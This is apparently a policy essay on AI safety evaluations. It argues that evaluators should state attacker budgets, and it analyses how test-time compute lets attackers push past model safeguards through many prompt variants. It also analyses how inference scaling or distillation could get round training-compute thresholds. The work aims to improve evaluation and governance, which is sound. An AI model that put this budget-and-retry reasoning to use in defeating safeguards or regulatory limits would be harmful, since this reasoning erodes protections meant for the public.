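Brown's proposal mostly concerns how capable a model becomes with more compute. Cerruti adds in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that attackers can also use compute to get past a model's safeguards. They can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve them, and put more effort into the versions that work best. Heavy spending makes economic sense if the attack is worth enough to them.

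Suppose a model wrongly answers one harmful request in 200. A tester who tries 100 prompts has a 61% chance of seeing no failures, and might call the model safe. An attacker who generates 1,000 prompts at a cent each pays $10 and has a 99% chance of getting at least one answer. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the provider doesn't notice a thousand similar requests. Both assumptions are more plausible for an open-weight model on private hardware than for a commercial service.

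Cerruti proposes that evaluators rate risk at several levels of attacker effort and state the conditions under which each safety claim holds. For example, an evaluator could replace "the model can't complete the attack" with "the model failed in 30 attempts costing $100 each, with a standard scaffold and no safeguards, so a success probably costs over $1,000". Readers could then work out whether the result is reassuring about a teenager, a criminal group or a state. They could also tell when a new scaffold or a cheaper model had made the claim out of date.

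### What company frameworks say about budgets

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the hacking thresholds that the Forum's six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published as of January 2026. None of the thresholds includes a budget in money or tokens.

Several of them do describe the attacker's skill. Amazon's refers to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive hacking. Microsoft's levels distinguish low-skilled attackers from more skilled ones. But two people with the same training can have very different budgets. If an attack costs $5,000 per success, a student who meets Amazon's description probably can't afford it, while an equally skilled member of a criminal group can.

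The Frontier Model Forum writes that a model crosses a critical threshold when it meaningfully reduces the "expertise, resources, or time" that a low-skilled attacker needs, which is close to a measure of cost. But the companies don't define words such as "significant" and "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that this leaves developers to use their own judgement and makes companies hard to compare. The threshold could instead be that a low-skilled attacker can complete a specified attack for under $1,000, including retries. Two companies would then be measuring the same thing, even if they disagreed about the measurement.

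The Forum also observes that frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's framework is an exception, as its highest level includes helping a well-resourced expert carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. The companies don't say how little an attack must cost to count as widely accessible, or how much they would spend to find out what a state could do.

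Google DeepMind has gone furthest in describing how it deals with the effort other people may put into eliciting a model's capabilities. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, commits it to seek "appropriate" scaffolding and inference compute in its tests, but doesn't give an amount. Google DeepMind also recognises that others may put in much more effort than its own evaluators do, and concludes that the evaluations need to be conservative.

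Part of that caution comes from alert thresholds, which Google sets slightly below the level of capability it considers critical. The margin is meant to allow for progress between tests, so that a model that stays below the alert doesn't lead to a critical one before the next round. But an attacker with a larger budget than the evaluators can also use up that margin. If tests are six months apart and costs fall 13-fold a year, a success becomes 3.6 times cheaper between them. An attacker who spends ten times as much as Google's evaluators already has a larger advantage than that on the day of the test.

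One of Google's thresholds includes a cost condition. A model reaches the "automation" level for AI research when it can fully replace any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". The misuse thresholds have no such condition. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to help for "low to medium resourced actors", but the framework gives no figure for what such an actor can spend.

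OpenAI's framework comes closer to Brown's position in one respect. According to AI Lab Watch, it treats the result of any one-time attempt to elicit a capability as a lower bound. That is a sensible way to read a score, but it doesn't show how much higher the true capability could be. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. That would be an opportunity to add budgets.

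Outsiders could compare those budgets only if developers followed common testing rules. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* called for proper elicitation and consistent protocols across models. Ten months later, the Forum's report on hacking risks still described a lack of standard elicitation methods, which made developers' results difficult to compare. If one company spends $1,000 on prompts and tools that work badly and another spends $1,000 on a good scaffold, their scores won't be comparable even though their budgets are equal.

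### Thresholds on training compute

Governments have mostly regulated by the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to check than what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises these rules and the companies' frameworks because they specify what developers must do as capability rises but barely address who may obtain that capability. It proposes tiers of access, which could use the existing thresholds and evaluations.

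Tiered access might work for a closed model, whose provider can check users, but it can't control use of an open-weight model after release. The cost of running the open-weight model then becomes one of the main remaining barriers. A training threshold gives no information about that cost. The same successful attack could cost ten times as much with one model as with another, even if both were trained with 10^25 operations, and that difference could change as soon as a provider cuts its prices.

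The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a stricter international agreement, which would stop the development of superintelligence until it can be developed safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and oversight for those above 10^22. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model.

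The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested two ways that test-time compute could undermine such limits. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he examines what happens if developers improve models by using more compute to run them instead of to train them. A permitted model could then reach forbidden capabilities after release. Ruiloba Portilla's analysis for MIRI, which represents his own views, tests this concern and concludes that training thresholds remain useful because extra tokens eventually stop helping.

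His exchange rate gives a rough price for getting around the limit. Ord worried that a model trained with 10^24 operations could be made to perform like one trained with 10^27. That is three tenfold steps, so at 25 times as many tokens per step, the smaller model would need about 16,000 times as many tokens. At the 14-fold rate that Ruiloba Portilla's own token counts imply, it would need about 3,000 times as many. A task that costs $10 with the larger model would cost $30,000 to $160,000 with the smaller one at the same token price, if the smaller model could do it at all.

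Those costs would keep most people out, but perhaps not for long. If the cost of running permitted models fell 13-fold a year, a 3,000- to 16,000-fold penalty would disappear in three to four years. An agreement that limited training would probably slow the decline, because some of the decline comes from new models. But better software and chips would keep reducing the cost unless the agreement covered them too. Anyone relying on a training threshold would need to keep measuring what permitted models can do with large budgets, and lower the threshold if the cost per success approached what many people could pay.

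Ord's other argument is more worrying because it suggests there could be less warning. A developer could run a model at great expense to produce high-quality solutions, then train a model of similar size on them. The new model would reach the same results with much less test-time compute, and the developer could repeat the process. If a dangerous task costs $10,000 per success and a developer collects 1,000 successes for $10 million, the trained model might then do the task for a few dollars. Everyone with access to the new model would benefit from spending that only one developer could afford, and the cost would drop at once instead of over two or three years.

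Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether developers already do this in a loop, but he finds that the conditions are in place, because running models has become much cheaper and developers increasingly build small models that are cheap to run. MIRI's proposed limit on further training would apply to the second half of the process only if the training took more than 10^23 operations. Teaching a model one narrow skill from 1,000 examples would take far less. If each solution were 100,000 tokens long, training a model with 32 billion active parameters on every example once would take about 2 × 10^19 operations, or one five-thousandth of the limit.
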